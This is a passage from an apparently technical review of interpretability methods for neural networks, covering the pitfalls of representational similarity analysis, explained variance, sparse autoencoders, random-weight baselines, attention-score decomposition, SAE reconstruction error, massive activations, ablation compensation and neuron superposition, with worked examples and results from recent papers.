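This bias also affects comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlate the two lists of distances.

Suppose that a and b are independent features with values 1 and −1, and that one network stores them as (3a, b). This gives a nine times the variance of b, close to the ratio in the experiment. Two other networks store only a or only b. The squared distances between inputs are

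| Inputs differ in | Network with (3a, b) | Network with a | Network with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| b only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with the first network | 1 | 0.99 | −0.41 |

The first network stores b as reliably as a, but under RSA it looks almost identical to the network that ignores b and unlike the one that computes only b. If the first network stored the features as (a, b), its correlations with the other two networks would both be 0.5.

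Lampinen and colleagues show the same pattern in trained networks. A network that learned both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same input bits. So when two language models have similar activation distances, as Picozzi found, they may mainly share the simplest and most common features.

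### Does a high share of variance mean that little is missing?

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested this directly in GPT-2 by projecting the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its leading principal components and measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal.

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
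| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Salfati proposes measuring a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity (how much a small push along it changes the prediction). However, Salfati found that average sensitivity was about the same in all directions. The product would then be roughly proportional to variance, so the formula can't explain the results in the table.

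The very long vectors that can dominate PCA might explain the damage. If one vector in 256 is 50 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 91% of their total squared length, and the discarded dimensions hold most of what distinguishes the other tokens. Errors may also build up over six blocks, so the table probably overstates the damage from a single projection. But it shows that dimensions holding 99% of the variance can leave out much of what the model needs. The J-space, by contrast, holds a small share of the variance but has a large effect on the output.

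Explained variance is also a weak guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as in real text. The four kinds of sparse autoencoder they tested all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common.

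The failure is avoidable, since the fourth kind, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. The test is also fairly crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B had 80 to 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions. But nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so a researcher who sees only the 71% can't tell which case applies.

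Even when an SAE reconstructs activations almost perfectly, the interpreted features may explain much less of the variance. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), an SAE explained 99.7% of the variance at the position where a model has to name the right person, but the 15 features that seemed to carry information about the names explained only 30.7%. The remaining variance could be unrelated to the names, or it could contain more information about them in a form the SAE's features don't reveal.

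A plot can show the wrong shape even when it captures most of the variance. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) describes measurements of fossil teeth whose first two components explain about 94% of the variance. A plot of those components suggests a cluster, but other methods find a ring.

### Features of the activations or features of the model?

Some critics argue that the problem goes beyond variance, and that any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations, which describe how the data are spread out. These may differ from features of the model, which are the quantities its later layers use.

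A network with two neurons is enough to show the difference. It computes the absolute value of a number x:

h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), output = h₁ + h₂ = |x|.

If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first principal component of h points along (1, −1) and explains 80% of the variance. An activation's position along this component is proportional to x, including its sign, but has no effect on the output. The output depends only on the position along (1, 1), which explains the other 20%. An SAE would not find the (1, 1) direction. It could rebuild every activation from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one active at a time, and a researcher would correctly label them "positive x" and "negative x", even though the next layer receives only |x|.

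The unused direction is an artefact of how the network computes the function, and larger networks have many more such directions. If ten neurons together approximate x², nine of the ten dimensions of their activity have no effect on the result. An MLP block may compute thousands of functions with overlapping groups of neurons. The unused directions would then be hard to recognise, because they also vary with each function's inputs and can look meaningful.

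Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model doesn't use. Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and y happens to equal x² in all its data. The activations lie on a parabola, but the network doesn't use the parabola to add and would add any other pair just as well. The circle of months in language models could sometimes be such a pattern, since Karkada and colleagues derived it from text statistics without assuming that anything uses it.

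Even when the model uses a curve, an SAE may divide it up differently than the model does. If a curve winds through ten dimensions, an SAE with 500 dictionary vectors may assign one to each short segment. The model might instead use 100 directions, closely spaced where small differences affect its predictions and far apart elsewhere. The SAE has no information about which differences affect the predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with different random starting points match poorly, and similarly recommends treating their features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Older SAEs, which penalise the total strength of the active features, were more consistent across starting points than newer ones that fix the number of active features.

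The sparsity penalty can also merge features that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model stores the colour and shape of red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can reconstruct the activations with separate features for colour and shape, so that two are active for each object. It can also use one feature for each combination, such as "red square", so that only one is active. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the combinations because they need fewer active features.

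When more features are active at once, an SAE can favour separate features over combined ones. For example, three colours and three shapes in every pairing activate nine combined features but only six separate ones. The SAE still learns whichever description has fewer active features, and the model may use the other one.

### How far do interventions and gradients help?

Researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes. This can show that the feature's direction overlaps with one the model uses, but it can't by itself show that the two are the same. In the absolute-value network, moving h along (1, −1) leaves the output the same, so the test correctly rejects the first principal component. But moving h along (1, 0) changes the output, because (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction that matters. The SAE's "positive x" feature would therefore pass,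 although the next layer never receives it as a separate quantity.

Gradients are more informative here. The gradient of the output with respect to h is (1, 1) for every x, so a single backward pass gives the right direction. The J-lens, which averages Jacobians, uses the same kind of information, and so do attribution graphs. Critics of activation-only methods accept this reply because it supports their main point that the decomposition must account for what later layers do.

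Analyzing several layers may not show what the model computes. If an MLP block merely rotates a curve that the model doesn't use, the curve is present both before and after the block, and a crosscoder trained on both layers would still divide it into features. The method needs to examine how one layer's values affect the next, not just find patterns that appear in both.

Another reply is that people need concepts they can understand, even if the model uses different ones. Someone who knows the effects of "red square" and "red circle" can combine them to work out the effect of "red". This seems right for some purposes, such as checking whether a model detects a colour at all. It is less helpful for explaining a mechanism. A list of neuron activations also contains all the information, but explaining the mechanism requires finding the right combinations, which means looking at the later computation.

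### What appears in a network that has learned nothing?

If an analysis gives similar results for a trained network and a random one, those results are not evidence of learned computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that a linear probe could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then was scored on how well it could use the explanation to recognise tokens where the feature was active. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. They fell almost to chance in a control where every occurrence of a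 token received a new random embedding.

The control suggests that random transformers do so well because they still give every occurrence of "bank" the same starting vector, and some of that information survives the random layers. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "bank", and "the word bank" will be an accurate explanation of it. Heap and colleagues also show that multiplying a sparse sum of directions by any matrix gives another sparse sum, so a random layer can preserve superposition that was already in its input.

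Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did separate the trained models from the random ones. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. So the SAEs do find something in trained models that random ones lack, but the average explanation score doesn't reflect it.

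Korznikov and colleagues used real models and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze the dictionary vectors at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let the vectors change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at or above 0.8. The table gives results for two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B at several sparsity levels.

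| Test | Fully trained | Cosine of at least 0.8 | Fixed random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Explanation accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Editing one fact about a city or other entity | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The third row supports this well. Among more than 70,000 features, one will often track a concept even if that feature's direction is random.

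The middle column is less damaging than it looks, because these SAEs still had a lot of room to learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. When the vectors are completely fixed, the reconstruction and editing scores drop clearly. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, and the fixed vectors scored only slightly higher.

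Random models are also a useful check on interventions. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible nonlinear maps can get perfect scores on random models, and found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. Comparing the complexity of the maps needed for trained and random models may therefore be more informative than a perfect score.

### From a shape that is present to a shape that the model uses

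Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separate four claims that an accurate probe can seem to establish together. They tested these claims on two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the number helix. Each test case is one concept, such as a digit or a carry, in one layer of one model, with the activations prepared in one way.

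| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable | Average activations differ between its values more than with shuffled labels | 89% of 1,620 cases |
| The activations form a certain shape | The shape fits much better than a smooth cubic curve | 338 cases with strong support for one exact shape |
| The shape belongs to this concept | It stands out more after the removal of related concepts | 19% of 1,330 cases |
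| The output depends on the shape | Changing its directions has more effect than changing random ones | About equally often whether or not the shape passed the previous test |

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases (3%) passed all four tests, but the models may use more of the shapes than that, because the third test is very strict. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. A shape for the last digit may therefore come entirely from the representation of 21, and would then fail the third test even if later layers use it to produce the 1. The last row also suggests that a model can use a shape that belongs to a related concept. The third test helps identify what a shape represents, but failing it is not evidence that the model doesn't use the shape.

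The fourth test doesn't show that the shape itself matters. Kumar and colleagues changed the directions that the shape occupies but did not move activations along the shape. Changing these directions, which span at most five dimensions, had about 61% of the effect of changing the whole probe subspace, which has a median of nine. If the shape typically spanned all five, the effect was roughly proportional to the number of dimensions changed.

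Researchers can show that a model uses a subspace by patching in another value of the feature and correctly predicting the new output, with the controls described earlier. To show that the model uses the shape of the activations, they also need a prediction that would fail if the same values were arranged differently in the same subspace.

Steering can provide such a prediction. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving activations along a fitted curve changed the output through natural intermediate distributions, while moving them in a straight line produced unnatural ones. This is good evidence that points on the curve have a meaning for later layers that points off it lack, but weaker evidence that those layers compute with the curve, since unusual activations could disrupt the output for other reasons. The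 boundary heads in Haiku are stronger evidence of that, because the rotation between the two curves predicts where each head will respond in a line of text of any width.

These tests apply only to structure that someone has already found. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to change, so they may never causally test a low-variance feature. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same output, making the mechanism under study look like the only one. They recommend starting from the model's behaviour and checking what the known features fail to explain. In their two-task network, this would quickly reveal the missing feature, because changing the easy feature never affects the second output.

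In principle, a system could compute with features that none of these methods would find. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it can compute systematically with stored values that look meaningless. It is very slow, which may be one reason trained networks learn features that are easier to read.

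## Which steps does the geometric picture leave out?

Directions and paths describe the vectors a model computes. They reveal much less about how the model selects the operations that turn one vector into the next, and this selection varies with the prompt.

### A new linear map for every input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) presents a way to rewrite a transformer's entire computation on one input as a sum of matrix multiplications. Each nonlinear step multiplies a vector by something that itself depends on the input. RMSNorm multiplies h by 1/rms(h), a gated activation multiplies one quantity by a gate, and attention multiplies the value vectors by the attention weights. Golden ran the model, froze all these multipliers at the values they took, and treated everything else as linear. The output vector y is then

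y = J₁e₁ + J₂e₂ + … + J_T e_T,

where e_i is the embedding of token i and J_i is a matrix for that token. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this sum matched the real output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

The match follows from the algebra, as long as the linear layers have no constant terms, so the tiny error mainly confirms that the code works. For any nonzero vector and any output, some matrix maps the vector to that output, but Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", their leading singular vectors in Llama 3.2 3B matched "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side, and possible next words such as "most" and "first" on the output side.

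If we write x² as x · x and freeze one factor at x = 3, we get the linear function 3x. This reproduces the output at 3, but it doesn't predict what happens when the input changes. At 4, it gives 12 instead of 16. The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6, which describes the effect of a small change but doesn't reproduce the output, since 6 × 3 is 18, not 9. Ordinary Jacobians, like those behind the J-lens, have the same limitation.

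Golden also mixed the matrices from "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B while it continued "Here is a painting of the", and the model wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. So a frozen map can recognisably change the output for another prompt, although Golden calls these results a pilot and shows one example for each of three models.

A single attention head shows what the frozen map leaves unexplained. Suppose a prompt begins "Anna has a red cup and Ben has a blue cup" and ends with a question about the colour of either Anna's cup or Ben's. Earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so the vectors at "red" and "blue" are the same whichever question follows. The head's OV half turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the question is about Anna, the head gives the two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and outputs (0.9, 0.1). If it is about Ben, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 and the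 output is (0.1, 0.9).

Freezing the attention weights gives an exact linear map for each question, but applying Anna's map to Ben's question gives the wrong colour. The head's answer depends entirely on these weights, and the frozen map doesn't explain how they are computed. Freezing the gates in the MLP blocks has the same problem.

### Why does a head attend where it does?

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 mean that the two attention scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. To explain the head's choice, we have to explain this difference. If x_q is the normalised vector at the current position and x_k the one at the position the head might read, the score is

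s = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k / √d_head,

where d_head is the number of dimensions in the head. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. If x_q is a sum of feature directions a_i u_i and x_k is a sum of b_j v_j, then

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j) / √d_head.

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position, so neither feature determines the attention alone. In the cup example, it would be enough if the pair "asking about Anna" at the current position and "belongs to Anna" at "red" contributed 2.2.

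Real dictionaries also have a constant vector, which adds further terms, written out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). Some of them pair a feature at the current position with the constant at the other position. If we ignore position encoding and differences in normalisation, these terms are the same for every position the head could read, so the softmax cancels them. Terms that pair a feature at the other position with the constant at the current one make the head attend more or less to certain tokens, whatever the current token is.

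Anthropic's original attribution graphs can't explain attention weights because researchers held those weights fixed when building the graphs. Each node is an active feature, and each edge is one feature's contribution to another. The researchers also replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a block's output using a few active features. Fixing the attention weights and using transcoders made every edge a linear contribution that they could calculate exactly.

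*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the missing part is what needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from "Sally" in the text to "Sally" in the output, so it shows that the model copied the name but not why it chose that word to copy.

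To fill this gap, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and calculated which feature pairs raised each head's score and how much each head contributed to each edge. They worked from one layer to the next because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. The table shows what this added in three cases.

| Prompt | Graph with fixed attention | Feature pairs or preferences behind the attention | Effect of changing them |
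|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt Sally … Aunt" | "Sally" leads to "Sally" | Heads look for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles | Haiku predicts generic aunt names |
| The opposite of "petit" (small), in French | "Small" leads to "large" | "Opposite" at the current position, "adjective" at the word | Haiku predicts words for "small" |
| A multiple-choice question with answer B | "B" leads to "B" | Heads prefer positions with a "correct answer" feature, more so in multiple-choice questions | Moving the feature to another option shifts the answer |

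A fourth case shows that the answer can depend on which attention heads carry the information. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". In both graphs, the answer traced back to fairly generic features at "banana", with no clear reason for the difference, but different heads had carried the information. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of what the researchers call concordance heads and lowered those of discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries flipped the answer to "No".

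The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question. The two kinds of head also differ geometrically in a way that doesn't depend on any dictionary. The eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads, so a vector paired with itself tends to get a high score from concordance heads and a low score from discordance heads.

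These explanations cover attention scores but not attention weights. A head may attend to one position because the scores elsewhere are low, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand. The lists of feature pairs are also long, since 50 active features at each position give 2,500 pairs per head for every two positions. In models with rotary encodings, the score also depends on the distance between positions, which may not be in the residual stream.

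### Low-dimensional accounts of attention

A few dimensions can sometimes replace the long list of feature pairs, as with the rotation in Haiku's boundary heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for such dimensions without training a dictionary. They averaged the matrix qkᵀ over query-key pairs that match on some feature, and subtracted the average over pairs that don't match:

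ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match].

The difference ΔC cancels whatever is the same in both groups, and its singular vectors give the directions in which queries and keys store the feature.

Some attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the keys' contents within the five-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions moved attention from an item in one category to an item in another, far more than a swap in a random subspace did. But some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also use something other than these five directions.

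A second experiment used prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held the jam. Some heads found the box partly by its place in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and partly by the word "jam", which took nine or ten. Swapping both subspaces moved most of the attention to a different box. Again, part of the score remained unexplained, and the researchers had to decide in advance which features to look for. Superposition is a problem here too, because in small trained heads the method failed to recover the right number of dimensions when the features needed more than the head had.

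Other methods look for the relevant signals on each prompt. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional features that cause one token to attend to another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extends this approach to trace whole circuits from a single run of the model.

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model trained to use sparse attention needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the average edge in an attribution graph. The retrained model's circuits are easier to read, but they may not be the ones the original model used.

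### What does the path at one position hide?

The path at the last position shows the sum of what arrives from other positions, but not which positions contributed to it. If the text mentions "red" twice and both mentions produce the same vector, a head could output (0.9, 0.1) by reading one of them with weight 0.9 or each with weight 0.45. The path would be the same in both cases, but blocking the first mention would have very different effects.

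Some of the computation also happens at earlier token positions. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, an early head copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", which lets a later head find the name when "Aunt" appears again. The copying happens entirely at "Sally", so it doesn't affect the path at the last position until the later head reads the result.

A full description would need a path for every position and the attention weights that connect the positions. For 100 tokens, the larger gpt-oss model computes about 11.6 million such weights, one for each head and each pair of positions it can compare. The J-lens includes effects on later positions, but it averages over the attention patterns in its sample texts, so it can't show how a concept moved between positions on a particular prompt. How concepts enter the J-space is also still unknown.

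### What is in the part that dictionaries miss?

Features also don't capture all of an activation. In an attribution graph, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction from features appears as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Because of these nodes, Kamath and colleagues could not determine how Haiku recognised 1945 as the correct answer in the multiple-choice example.

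In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error e = h − ĥ left when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation h as ĥ, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from h to e and tested it on new activations. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A linear probe on h explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, so the size of the error is largely predictable from the activation. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

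Missing features can explain the predictable part of the dictionary's reconstruction error. If h = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ and the dictionary contains only u₁, the error is x₂u₂. A suitable linear probe can recover x₂ from h, so this error is a linear function of h. A larger dictionary could learn u₂ and remove the error.

The unpredictable part is harder to remove. For SAEs with the same number of active features, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, even though the total error shrank. It also affects the model's predictions, since adding either part of the error to the model's activations raised the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part did worse than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret.

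This part is called nonlinear error, but it can arise even when the model stores features linearly, because an SAE is itself a nonlinear function. For example, if an SAE sets every strength below 0.5 to zero, a feature leaves an error of 0.4 at strength 0.4 and none at strength 0.6, although its direction is the same. Poor choices about which features are active seem to explain only a small part of the nonlinear error, since using a slower search to choose them reduced it very slightly. Predicting the error from the SAE outputs of earlier components reduced it more, which suggests that some of it has structure that a dictionary for one layer doesn't capture.

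*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the distinction between the two parts of the error. Its SAEs, trained only on clinical text, had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, but a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear, as we would expect if a narrower subject lets the dictionary learn more of the missing directions. It remains unclear how much of the remaining error comes from curved features, from features that are active nearly all the time, or from imperfect training. Estimates are also difficult to compare because researchers use the term "dark matter" for several different quantities, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

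### Large activations that dominate distances

Geometric measures sometimes mainly reflect the least informative part of an activation. The vectors (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −1, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.99997, but without the first entry it is −0.74. If every activation has a first entry close to 1,000, that entry carries no information about the text, but it hides the informative differences in the other entries.

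Sun and colleagues explain how such massive activations arise. In one or two early MLP blocks, certain gated neurons have nearly parallel weights for the two terms they multiply, so the product is close to a square. For the affected entries, the block's output is approximately

λ(s · x)²,

where x is the normalised input, s is a direction that all these entries share, and λ is very large. Few tokens have an x that points along s, but for those that do, all the entries spike together in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers, and the 31st layer cancels it. In between, RMSNorm turns these tokens into almost the same vector whatever the text, so Sun and colleagues compare them to extra parameters of the model.

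The effect on standard measurements can be severe. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single principal component held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If w is this component's share and an SAE rebuilds it perfectly, then

unexplained share of the total = (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

Their SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main component.

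The component also distorts estimates of which features matter. An SAE can rebuild 2v from one feature along v with strength 2, or from two features, v + w and v − w, whose w parts cancel. Removing v − w then leaves a w that was not in the original activation, which raises the model's loss and makes the feature look important. In four models, removing only the parts outside the main component caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features that seemed most important had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

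A simple remedy is to subtract the main component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The rate for the whole dictionary hardly improved, so massive activations explain only part of the instability. Leaving out the first token is less reliable. It reduced the main component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%.

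A massive activation can be useful even if it carries no information about the text. Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which many heads attend to regardless of their content. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must attend to some token even when no token is relevant, as the counting head did when it attended to the line break.

The link between attention sinks and massive activations seems to depend on the architecture. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations cause sinks by making the first token's queries and keys nearly identical across texts. Consistent with this, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. But other designs can have sinks without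 massive activations. In a small test in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a change to how layers combine their outputs reduced the largest activation by 60%, while the share of attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations or attention sinks. Sun and colleagues could suppress each one separately without making the model worse at predicting text, but *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites a proof that sinks are necessary for a class of computations that depend on a trigger. These findings are compatible, since a model may need sinks for a few tasks that barely affect its average loss. It seems best to remove the dominant component when measuring distances between activations, but removing it when explaining an attention head could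 hide why the head stays inactive.

### When other heads make up for an ablation

Many of the causal tests described so far remove something and measure how much the output changes. This works less well if later layers respond to the change. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference between two answers, and head B, in a later layer, adds nothing. If removing A causes B to attend to the right token and add 1.5, the difference falls by only 0.5. With B's output frozen, it falls by 2. Both numbers are correct. The drop of 0.5 measures how much the model depends on A, and the drop of 2 measures what A contributed in the original run.

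Kamath and colleagues suspect this happened in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. To stop Haiku from copying the name, they had to change the input to roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They call this the "hydra head" effect and leave a detailed study for later. If several heads did the same job in the original run, that could also explain why they had to change so many, but not why freezing the others helped.

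Compensation could also contribute to disagreements between methods. Direct logit attribution gives head A a score of 2, while ordinary ablation gives it 0.5, so the two methods can rank heads very differently. This may be one reason Gema and colleagues mostly found different heads with their attribution score than with their causal test.

The feature-pair formula partly explains how compensation could work. If head A writes a feature that lowers head B's score for "Sally", removing A removes this negative term, and B starts to attend to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues' method calculates negative terms, so it could reveal such a link, but a researcher would have to know which later head to examine. RMSNorm can also compensate without any change in attention, as in the earlier example of a component that only lengthened the residual stream vector.

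Freezing later heads stops them from compensating for an ablation, but it also puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Running the ablation both with and without freezing is more informative, since a large gap between the results is a sign of compensation. This matters most when an ablation seems to do nothing. For example, the model could still do some tasks after the J-space's contents were removed, but it may normally use those contents for them.

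## Do neurons or weights explain more?

A model's weights and the nonlinear functions between them determine which operations it performs. Some researchers therefore explain models in terms of neurons, which the architecture defines. Others use parts of the weight matrices, which they first have to find.

### Axes that a rotation can't remove

The residual stream has no privileged basis, because changes to the weights can absorb any rotation. If we rotate every vector h by a matrix Q, an MLP block that computed W_out f(W_in h) still works once we replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out:

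Q W_out f(W_in Qᵀ Q h) = Q W_out f(W_in h).

The result is the old output, rotated like everything else. RMSNorm does not interfere, because a rotation preserves length.

The same rotation trick fails for neurons, because f acts on each entry separately. If two neurons receive (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45°, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). For ReLU neurons, the neighbouring matrices can always undo only reordering the neurons and scaling each one by a positive number, so the neuron axes are real features of the computation.

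In a gated MLP, the sign of a neuron is arbitrary. Its activation is SiLU(g · x)(u · x), where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and it multiplies an output vector v. Flipping the signs of both u and v flips the sign of the activation but leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Activations can be positive or negative, so researchers often study a neuron's two signs, or poles, separately.

Training can also create preferred axes in the stream. Massive activations, for example, appear in a few particular entries. Adam, the usual optimiser, is one likely cause, because it scales each weight's update separately and so treats rotated versions of a model differently. Guda argues that the unembedding direction of the predicted token is also privileged, but this direction changes with the prediction and would rotate with the rest of the model, so it doesn't make individual entries meaningful.

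An axis can be special without being meaningful. Whether a neuron stands for something a person can understand depends on what the model learned.

### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

Researchers turned from neurons to dictionaries of directions because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated features. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than features uses the same neurons for unrelated features because those features rarely occur together.

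In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this explanation was wrong for the classic cases. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find one of these cases in 2019, in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had concluded that the network stored "car" in this combination for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no published circuit elsewhere in which later neurons recover a feature this way.

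Cammarata's experiments with the architecture are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been interpretable. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

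Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's responses branch out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated. But a person can link almost any two concepts in enough steps. Following the neuron through training helps, because the links have to appear in order. Knowing how often judges find a link between responses from two different neurons would also help.

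For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two and on how many weak activations one counts. A "Titanic" neuron, for example, seemed to have unrelated jobs because the auditing tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

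Earlier ratings were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standards have changed since then. Rating the same neurons by the old and new methods would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

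Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream may still use superposition. The main experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* squeezed features into a vector with no nonlinearity, which resembles the stream more than a layer of neurons. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) expects something like superposition in the stream, where compression is much more necessary. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of only 768 dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved.

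### How many neurons does a prediction need?

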